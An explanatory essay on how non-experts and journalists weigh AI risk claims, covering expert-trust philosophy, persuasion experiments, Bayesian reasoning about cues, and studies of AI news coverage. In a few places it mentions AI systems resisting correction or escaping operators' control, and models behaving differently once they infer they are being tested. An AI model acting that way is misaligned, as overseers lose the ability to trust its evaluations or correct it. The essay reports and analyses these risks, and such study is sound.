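# How laypeople and journalists judge which AI risk claims to believe

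## Why non-experts judge AI risk claims by indirect signs

An AI risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) causes, or may cause, a particular harm, ranging from biased software to human extinction. The people who make these claims include academics, company executives, campaigners and politicians. Few readers can test the claims, and most reporters who pass them on can't either, so both groups rely on cues. A cue is a sign other than the argument itself, such as a professor's title or an employer's name, from which a person infers whether a claim is true. A heuristic is a quick rule that turns a cue into a judgement, such as "professors know best". Philosophers have asked when laypeople are justified in relying on cues, and psychologists have run experiments to find out when people do it.

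How much a reader needs cues depends on the kind of claim. Some claims concern present harms. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI diagnosis. Other claims concern misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. An everyday example is fraud with AI-generated content. Claims about loss of control describe AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, in the worst case "with no clear path to regaining control" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

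Discussions of loss of control often use the terms "alignment" and "existential risk." Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Most loss-of-control claims begin with a failure of alignment in a system capable enough to resist correction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Alignment failures and existential risks are distinct, since a misaligned system might do only modest damage and misuse could in principle also be catastrophic.

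Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside chatbots that make up facts. This grouping, though sensible for engineers, combines claims that newspaper readers can check with claims they cannot. Anyone can catch a chatbot's invented fact by looking it up. The evidence on loss of control consists largely of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, and it takes training to tell a good laboratory study of a language model from a bad one. Even specialists have trouble, because they still poorly understand the models' inner workings. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test may mean less than it seems to. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from AI scientists in several countries, still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a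 priority.

AI developers also hold much of the relevant evidence, and they have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Many have published frameworks for managing severe risks, but outsiders can say little about whether the companies follow them, because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. The claim is also about the future. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Readers cannot settle from past events whether later systems will have those capabilities.

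### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this predicament its standard form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of their own on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them as a test, and some limit of time, cost or ability prevents the novice from becoming an expert before having to decide. Can such a person have good grounds for trusting one expert more than the other? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might supply them:

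- the arguments each expert gives, for their own view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- third parties' appraisals of the two experts, including degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Non-experts have trouble judging an expert's argument directly because it rests mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. He calls statements that a novice can assess exoteric. For nearly everyone, the claim that a model behaved differently once it inferred that it was being tested is esoteric, while the claim that the person reporting this owns shares in the company is exoteric. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and they usually get only a shortened version of the argument through the press. They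 can still watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, this suggests that the first knows more, even to a listener who cannot tell whether the answers are right. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared research reports on new cancer drugs by sponsor. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could happen without anyone lying, because an interest can bias a sincere judgement. Bias across a whole field is harder for an outsider to see. Researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence, especially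 to outsiders, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may have biases or interests of their own, and suspects that this is the usual situation. It is familiar in AI, where a warning can bring in research grants and a reassurance can protect sales.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may eventually be able to check a claim that only experts can assess now. His example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. People in 2000 could only guess whether it was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things evidently has a method that others lack. A prediction of catastrophe can't be confirmed in time to help, so a novice has to look at the same person's nearer-term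 forecasts.

### When people weigh arguments and when they follow cues

Goldman asks what a novice may reasonably do, but psychologists have also studied what people actually do. Their best-known account is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. The model describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, the person examines the arguments. On the peripheral route, the person relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness, and thinks little about the content. People rely more on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments.

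Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the claim about motivation (Goldman here is the psychologist Rachel Goldman, not the philosopher). They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university's chancellor was collecting proposals for reform, and asked them to rate recordings for broadcast quality. In every recording, the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, which students tend not to want.

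The experimenters varied three things independently. Half the students heard that the changes would come the following year, and half that they would come in ten years, long after these students had left. Half heard that the proposal came from a class at a local high school, and half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor. The third variable was the strength of the arguments. The strong set used data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak set relied on opinion and anecdote, for instance that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both sets had eight arguments and were the same length, so students could not judge them simply by counting arguments.

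The averages below are standardised attitude scores, and higher scores mean more support for the exam. A comparison group that heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Exam would begin | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
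| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

For students who faced the exam themselves, changing the arguments from weak to strong made a difference of about 1.1 points on average, and changing the source from a school class to the Carnegie Commission made a difference of about 0.1. For students who did not face it, the difference was about 0.3 points for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. When the Carnegie Commission recommended the exam for a later generation, weak arguments were almost as persuasive as strong ones.

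The pattern is striking, but this famous experiment has two weaknesses. The interaction between personal stakes and source expertise only just reached statistical significance. The experiment also didn't fully separate argument quality from source expertise. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger gap than the Carnegie label produced (6.8 against 5.7). So the students were partly judging expertise by the arguments, which is close to what the philosopher Goldman recommends, and some of the apparent effect of argument quality may have come from their opinion of the source.

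Other experiments had similar results. Chaiken (1980) found that involved listeners changed their minds more after six arguments than after fewer, whereas uninvolved listeners responded to a likable speaker. The Missouri team objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, which is why they held it fixed. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found that famous athletes in magazine advertisements improved opinions of a product more when readers had little at stake. The main problem is the meaning of "involvement". Johnson and Eagly argued that separate research traditions had defined it differently, and the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes the tests of whether personal stakes produce unbiased thinking as "somewhat unstable".

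The result may not apply directly to AI. Even if people follow cues because the harm seems distant, it is doubtful that they would examine the arguments if they felt the danger. The students in Missouri could follow either set of arguments without any training. Someone badly frightened by a claim about loss of control has all the motivation the model requires, but may still be unable to tell a strong technical argument from a weak one. Under the model, a person who can't tell them apart will still rely on cues, however much is at stake.

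### Vigilance instead of laziness

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. On this view, relying on cues helps protect people from being misled, whereas the language of two routes makes it sound like a way of saving effort. The argument is partly evolutionary. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but the interests of speaker and hearer rarely coincide exactly, and if hearers believed everything, speakers would often do best by deceiving them. Communication stays worthwhile only if hearers adjust their trust. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends this account against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian and argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers watch them.

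Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of ordinary trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because they all pay a little attention to the people around them, and more when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

A vigilant listener judges whether a speaker is competent and whether they are benevolent, meaning willing to share what they really know. Both judgements depend on the topic and the occasion. Someone may trust a dealer on Japanese prints in general but trust her less when she has a print to sell. Children seem to make both judgements early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

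People also check a claim's content by noticing whether it conflicts with the background beliefs they used to understand it. This takes little effort because it involves only those few beliefs, but it can go wrong for the same reason. Someone who hears that AI may escape human control, for example, compares the claim with whatever they already believe about computers, which may be mistaken.

The older evidence for gullibility is weaker than it looked. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and check it afterwards. But participants had no use for the knowledge that a Monishna is not a star. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated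 the procedure with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

The vigilance account synthesizes other people's findings and describes several of its own assumptions as rather speculative. It also has to explain why the Missouri students largely ignored the source when they had the most at stake. A defender could reply that the experiment varied only the source's competence, since neither a school class nor the Carnegie Commission had an obvious reason to deceive anybody. With AI risk, suspicious readers often ask first about the speaker's motives, and the experiment doesn't show that careful readers would or should disregard them.

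Both accounts predict that people will judge claims about loss of control largely by source, but they expect different kinds of failure. If people follow cues out of laziness, the remedy is to make them care more. On the vigilance account, people already care, and they make errors because their sensible checks don't work on some material. Sperber and colleagues think this happens often with information that spreads through a whole population, and they call vigilance on that scale "short-sighted". In conversation, a listener may well notice that two friends got a story from the same place. Few people notice when the same is true of a reputation or a widely shared opinion, and many reputations persist because people accept and repeat them on the basis that others do.

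### How much a cue is worth

To say that a cue misleads, or that people make too little of it, one needs a standard for how much it ought to move them. Probability theory provides one, the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing the cue, and posterior odds are those they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears with true claims divided by how often it appears with false ones.

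Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then learns of a cue, such as an endorsement by a professor in the field. Suppose also that this cue appears with 60% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. The posterior odds are therefore 2 to 4, which is a probability of 2 in 6, or about 33%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The cue appears with 12 of the true claims and 24 of the false ones, so 12 of the 36 claims with the cue, or a third, are true.

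The professor's endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, which raises its probability from 20% to about 33%. A reader who jumps to 60% has treated the cue as though its ratio were 6, and one who stays at 20% has treated it as worthless. Both have misjudged the cue, whether or not the claim proves true. The absence of an endorsement is also informative. Of the 100 claims, 64 lack one, and 8 of those are true, so a reader who learns that no professor has endorsed the claim should drop to 12.5%. A cue that appears at the same rate among true and false claims has a ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's estimate, however impressive it seems.

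A person's initial belief in a claim matters as much as the cue. Someone who initially gives the claim a 1% chance of being true should raise that to about 2% after the same endorsement from a professor. Two people can therefore agree on how much weight the endorsement deserves and still disagree widely about AI.

Likelihood ratios are hard to calculate for loss-of-control claims because nobody has a list of these claims already sorted into true and false, so nobody can count how often each cue accompanies each kind. Figures that look like likelihood ratios often are not. Friedberg's 38% and 5%, for example, compare sponsors and do not show which conclusions were correct. For AI risk, one has to estimate a ratio from neighbouring subjects, or by considering what would make the cue appear if the claim were true and what would make it appear even if the claim were false. Often one can tell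 only whether the ratio is well above 1, near 1 or below 1, but that is enough to identify some mistakes.

One of these mistakes is counting the same evidence twice. If a second professor endorses the claim, with the same ratio of 2 and by a separate route, the odds double again, from 1 to 2 up to even, and the reader should be at 50%. If the second professor merely repeats the first, the reader should stay at 33%. Goldman shows why by splitting the likelihood ratio for two endorsements, X and Y, into two factors:

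ratio for X and Y together = (ratio for X) × (how likely Y is, given X, if the claim is true ÷ how likely Y is, given X, if it is false)

A blind follower is certain to believe whatever a guru believes, true or false, so the second factor is 1 divided by 1. The follower's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers. The second factor is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the follower agrees just as often when the guru is wrong.

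Y's agreement with X adds weight only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That could be because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasons. If Y is only partly independent of X, the agreement still adds some weight, but less. If Y endorses 80% of the true claims that X endorses and 60% of the false ones, the second factor is 1.33, and the reader in the example should move from 33% to 40%.

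A reader cannot assume that two people are independent sources just because they have never met. The philosopher John Pollock suggested this assumption as a default, but Goldman answered that people who work in the same field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person. Different kinds of cue can also depend on each other. Institutions award credentials partly to people who share the basic beliefs of those already inside, so a professor's title and the agreement of other professors overlap as evidence. Ten newspaper articles that all quote one researcher count as one source, whether that researcher warns of catastrophe or dismisses it.

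## Whom journalists quote and which risks they report

People who read about AI risk in the news judge experts whom a reporter has already chosen. Researchers study these choices through content analysis, in which they collect a sample of texts and systematically classify each one by source, topic or frame. Framing a subject means emphasizing some aspects of it over others. A reporter can frame a hospital's new diagnostic software as a story about waiting lists or about patients' privacy, and both stories may be accurate.

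Some critics of AI coverage say that journalists repeat the optimism of the companies that sell AI, while others say that journalists spread panic about human extinction. Both complaints concern decisions that reporters and editors make in a rough order, starting with which event gives them a reason to write.

### From the occasion to the headline

Companies prompt much of the news about AI. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a much-cited 2018 factsheet from Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation.

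Deadlines plausibly favour stories about product launches over stories about gradual harms, such as doctors losing their skill at spotting tumours. A reporter with a few hours to file can finish a story about a launch because it has a date, a press release and an executive willing to talk, all of which a gradual harm lacks. This is an inference, since content analysts see only finished articles, but it fits Brennen's observation that the media industry had been cutting specialist reporting on science and technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that in Brazil, too, technology outlets drove the coverage of new products, while business outlets wrote mostly about finance. When AI featured in a story about a literary prize, journalists described only the event and some of its repercussions.

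The occasion for an article also affects which risks journalists mention. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analysed 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. Software sorted the articles by vocabulary into 14 clusters, which Nguyen and Hekman treated as frames, and searched for terms connected with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. They checked 210 articles by hand and agreed with the software's choice of frame in 90% of cases. Among articles about government and regulation, 69% referred to biased data and 60% to surveillance. Among articles about the development of the technology itself, the figures were 11% and 12%. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the downsides of a new technique may seem too distant to mention until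 somebody turns it into a product. If so, reporters covering a research paper will tend to leave out risks that reporters covering a parliamentary hearing would include.

In the British sample, a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. The entrepreneur Elon Musk came up in 12% of all articles.

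*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes Shaping AI, a study that combined an analysis of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists who covered AI in those years. One journalist explained the choice of sources by asking who could be better placed to talk about AI "other than the one who is actually making it". Quoting AI's makers is a sensible rule for a reporter who, like Goldman's novice, cannot judge the claims directly, though the makers also have the most to gain from a favourable story.

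The same rule leads many reporters to the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 Canadian articles. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists hardly appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a later Reuters Institute factsheet on news mentions of the 150 most cited academic experts on AI in Britain and the United States. Ten scholars received about 70% of the attention in both countries, and women made up only 6% of the sample.

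Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors, but a handful of "alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the articles. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 for *Wired* and the *New York Times*. Specialists like these probably judge technical claims better than generalists would, but they also make the coverage less independent than the number of articles suggests. Canadian newspapers in the 2010s often quoted the same four experts on AI, so someone who read several papers may have felt that experts everywhere agreed.

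In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) counted the sources in *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that reporters tended to call people inside companies "AI experts", whereas one article introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". People from outside the industry typically appeared as sceptics.

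These figures show whose account of the technology readers are most likely to get, but they don't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018, because Barakat counted people in one American newspaper and the British researchers reported a share of articles in six outlets. It is also hard to infer what people said from who employs them, because an executive who promises cures for cancer and an executive who warns of catastrophe both count as industry. A reporter who cannot tell which expert is right may quote one from each side to be safe. This can produce false balance, meaning equal space for two sides when the evidence or expert opinion is unequal.

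How an article frames AI is closely related to whom it quotes. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it gave more prominence to benefits or to costs. They also coded whether the people quoted were invested in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers who were building it as invested.

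| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that quoted former employees leaned towards costs in 56% of cases, and those that quoted politicians or officials did so in 63%. The occasion for a story may well determine both its sources and its frame, rather than the sources determining the frame. A reporter covering a launch calls the developer and writes about what the product can do, while a reporter covering a scandal calls other people and writes about what went wrong. A critic's departure can also be the occasion for a story, which makes the critic the obvious person to quote. Vicsek and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team who lost her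 job there in a dispute over the technology.

Journalists who quoted only invested people sometimes still focused on downsides, supplying the criticism themselves. This happened in 38% of such articles in the *New York Times* and 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*, but these percentages are based on small numbers, since the sample was 52 articles across three newspapers.

Journalists' lack of technical training matters most for what their stories leave out. "There's only room for so much depth about technical issues", one Canadian journalist said, and the experts in the Canadian coverage rarely discussed how the technology worked. In Barakat's sample, the word "chatbot" occurred 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" occurred fewer than 20. An article that doesn't explain how the technology works also omits most of the argument for or against a risk, so even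 readers who would rather weigh the reasons have to rely on cues.

The headline, which comes last, has the most readers and the least room for qualification, and editors know which headlines attract readers. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives several examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. An essay in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's site on the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argues that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more attention. She cites only popular articles, and nobody has listed the frightening ones that few people opened. Still, an editor who has seen such numbers has a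 reason to choose the more alarming of two accurate headlines, and an editor without technical knowledge may not notice when a headline claims more than the article.

### Which harms journalists write about

Before ChatGPT, journalists at large newspapers wrote mostly about harms that were already happening. About 55% of the articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample referred to at least one of the four risks they searched for. Biased data appeared in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621 and false information in 279. Coverage became more critical over the decade. Nguyen and Hekman did not search for terms about loss of control, so their figures don't measure how often it came up.

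Vicsek and colleagues had coders read 208 whole articles. The most common criticism was that AI did not work well enough, which appeared in 53% of them. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27%, and concerns about bias or inequality in 25%. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Terms such as "superintelligence" were rare, and journalists tended to criticise them when they appeared.

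Worry about losing control of AI was not new, however. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that Fast and Horvitz had analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hopes for healthcare. These results are compatible, since a concern can grow for decades and still occupy a tiny share of the news.

The launch of ChatGPT changed both the amount of AI coverage and its content. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after the launch, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. Earlier researchers had relied heavily on the *New York Times*, which most people don't pay to read. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situation described in each of 49,120 sentences.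 For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images gets the label "Warning", with the artists as speaker. This method distinguishes a warning about AI from a joke or an advertisement more reliably than counting frightening words does.

The number of articles rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists linked AI with danger more often. The tenfold figure may be too high because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The team did not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language.

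The largest count of existential-risk coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles related to AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the articles that reported negative effects, summarised each effect and assigned it to a category. This left 16,312 articles with at least one harm, and an article could fall into several categories:

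- societal risks, such as job losses and political deception: 50.6%;
- legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9%;
- cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI: 14.2%;
- content safety risks, such as sexual images of children: 8.3%;
- existential risks, including extinction, loss of control and misaligned AI: 7.2%;
- environmental risks: 1.9%.

The 7.2% is a share of the articles that reported a harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or slightly under 3% of everything the team collected about AI. By either measure, journalists wrote far more about jobs, elections, privacy and bias than about human extinction.

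The exact percentages are uncertain. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's categories for 1,060 summaries with those two people had assigned, and found that about 15% of the model's choices were clearly wrong. They dropped the categories on which it did worst. They also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so subscription newspapers are underrepresented. Errors on this scale could change existential risk's share by a few percentage points but could hardly make it the dominant theme.

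In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a stricter classification than in their 27-country study to compare articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The model matched human coders much better, with an accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1, against 0.60 in the 27-country study. Priorities differed by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up in 45% of South African articles about harm and 25% of Israeli ones. Malicious use came up in 39% of Australian articles and 31% of American ones.

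About 20% of the American articles concerned "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but that category includes both software that gives unreliable answers and systems that might escape control, as does Bengio and colleagues' heading "malfunctions". The 7.2% from the 27-country study is therefore still the better estimate for existential risk. Its data stop in October 2024, so it misses two years of news, including the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026.

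### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The British researchers already saw a political divide in 2018. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, including investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. But Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in early 2023.

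In the American part of the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues took 7,893 articles about AI harms from 69 outlets and sorted the outlets by their ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. The table compares outlets at the two ends of the rating scale.

| Harm | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
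| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-biased outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-biased ones, but the two groups meant different things by it. Writers in left-biased outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour and that facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman. Writers in right-biased outlets complained that AI systems were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Reports of malicious use differed in the same way. Writers in left-biased outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories, while those in right-biased outlets feared that government would use it to suppress conservative opinion. Two readers could therefore agree in a survey that "AI bias" is a serious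 problem and have opposite problems in mind.

Coverage of safety failures also differed by political leaning. In the examples that Allaham and colleagues give, left-biased outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. In the 27-country count, existential risk likewise appeared in more of the right-biased outlets' articles about harm (9.1%) than the left-biased outlets' (6.8%). This gap is small compared with the model's error rate. It casts doubt on the idea that fear of extinction is a theme of the left-wing press, but it is too small to show that it is a theme of the right-wing press.

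Political leaning is also hard to separate from readership. Vicsek and colleagues found that 58% of articles in the *Wall Street Journal* presented mostly benefits, compared with 38% in the *New York Times* and 29% in the *Washington Post*. The *Journal* leans further right than the other two, but it is also a business newspaper, and Vergeer found that Dutch business newspapers covered AI more favourably than national ones. In the American data, attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm also doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right. Outlets rated right of centre wrote about it most, at 40.2%, while those at the far right wrote about it least. An outlet's audience and subject matter may explain its coverage of AI as much as its politics does.

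### Hype, panic or both

The complaint about hype fits the older evidence best. In the British study, journalists often presented AI products as solutions to public problems, including cancer and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution. The Canadian team drew similar conclusions and, in a companion article, *Freezing out* (2023), asked why the legacy media so rarely convey controversies in research.

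In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, elite American newspapers were mildly optimistic about AI, but calling their coverage hype would be a stretch. Most articles contained no grand promises, and journalists wrote more often that AI had fallen short of earlier ones. One article, for example, presented IBM's Watson as a lesson in technological hubris. The grand promises that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Still, benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of articles, while costs were more prominent in 37%. Of the 41% of articles that compared the present with the future, the vast majority described the future as at least somewhat better.

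Weiss-Blatt complains about a later period, describing a flood of doomsday stories in the months after ChatGPT's launch, including a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "The End of Humanity". She also cites Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This is weaker evidence of doomsday coverage than it seems, because the other 87% would include any headline that wasn't positive, such as one about students cheating with ChatGPT.

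*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tests more directly whether journalists panicked about AI in particular, which should make their AI stories gloomier than their other stories. It compares 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, with 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. Two language models classified each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed. The estimated chance that a North American article was negative was 33.1% for AI stories and 40.8% for the others. In the other regions, it was between 12.8% and 14.7% for AI stories.

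North American journalists were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to tell AI stories as cautionary tales. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone, this gap shrank to 5 points. They conclude that most of the extra caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting.

The 4,000 comparison articles may not represent ordinary news, because they were rejects from the same keyword search and either mention AI in passing or contain something like "Air India". Adjusting for tone may also remove some of the concern that the researchers wanted to measure, since an article about a real danger will have a negative tone because of that danger. And the "negative" category doesn't distinguish biased software from extinction. But the central result, that North American AI news was less negative than the comparison articles, doesn't depend on the adjustment. It counts strongly against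 the claim that the North American press as a whole has treated AI with special dread.

However, averages over nearly three years can hide a burst of alarm. If coverage grows tenfold and the share of frightening articles stays the same, there are still ten times as many of them. Ryazanov and colleagues found that AI's association with danger grew at the same time as coverage. A regular reader in the spring of 2023 would have seen far more warnings than a year earlier, even though most AI stories were about something else. Weiss-Blatt herself writes that the mood later moved from threat towards opportunity.

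So both complaints can be right about different material. Product stories, business newspapers and articles that quote only developers are mostly optimistic. Alarm is most visible in headlines, opinion pieces and coverage from the months after ChatGPT's release. Piper and Pearman also found that North American AI stories were most negative when they were about politics and generally more positive when they were about healthcare, computer chips or finance. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges plenty of sensational coverage of killer robots, but argues that the larger problem is journalists taking industry's claims at face value.

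The two kinds of coverage can come from the same sourcing habit. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, and Bengio signed it. Like a product launch, the letter gave reporters a date, a quotable text and famous names. Dandurand and colleagues had criticised the press for repeating the optimism of a few computer scientists, and they criticised it again for repeating their alarm. Reporters had kept asking the same people, some of whom had changed their message. On this account, more diverse sources would help correct both faults.

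Dandurand and colleagues also argue that the letter overshadowed present harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. That may have been true for a few weeks, but it is hard to reconcile with the 27-country count, in which societal and legal risks each came up several times as often as existential ones.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring belief in "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI is bound to transform society but nobody knows whether for good or ill. Journalists in all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Magalhães argues that reporters who present AI as inevitable serve large technology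 companies, even when their tone is critical, because they leave little room for people who want to stop or reverse its spread. He and Smit think that the choice between hype and panic misses something. An enthusiastic article and a terrified one can both assume that the technology will do what its makers predict. Studying newspaper coverage can't establish whether that assumption is mistaken.

Weiss-Blatt also objects that journalists who quote warnings of catastrophe rarely mention that many of the people issuing them belong to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism grew up around online forums about better reasoning, and effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. A few wealthy donors have financed much of the work on AI risk in both. Readers could use that information, just as they could use the fact that an optimistic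 industry source owns shares. Her claim that reporters rarely include it is less certain, because it rests on her own reading of the coverage.

### What article counts leave out about readers

Researchers often introduce content analyses by pointing out that the media influence public opinion, but the analyses don't measure how many people read each article. They give an unread article the same weight as a magazine cover that millions of people saw, so a 7% share of articles could be much more or much less than 7% of what people read about AI. If the *Guardian*'s figures are typical, counting articles understates how much people read about catastrophe.

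Many of the counts also record what journalists mentioned but not whether they believed it. An article that ridicules the idea of extinction and one that endorses it may both be counted as coverage of existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues excluded costs that an article described as unlikely, but they coded possible and certain costs the same way, even though readers may react very differently to "could" and "will".

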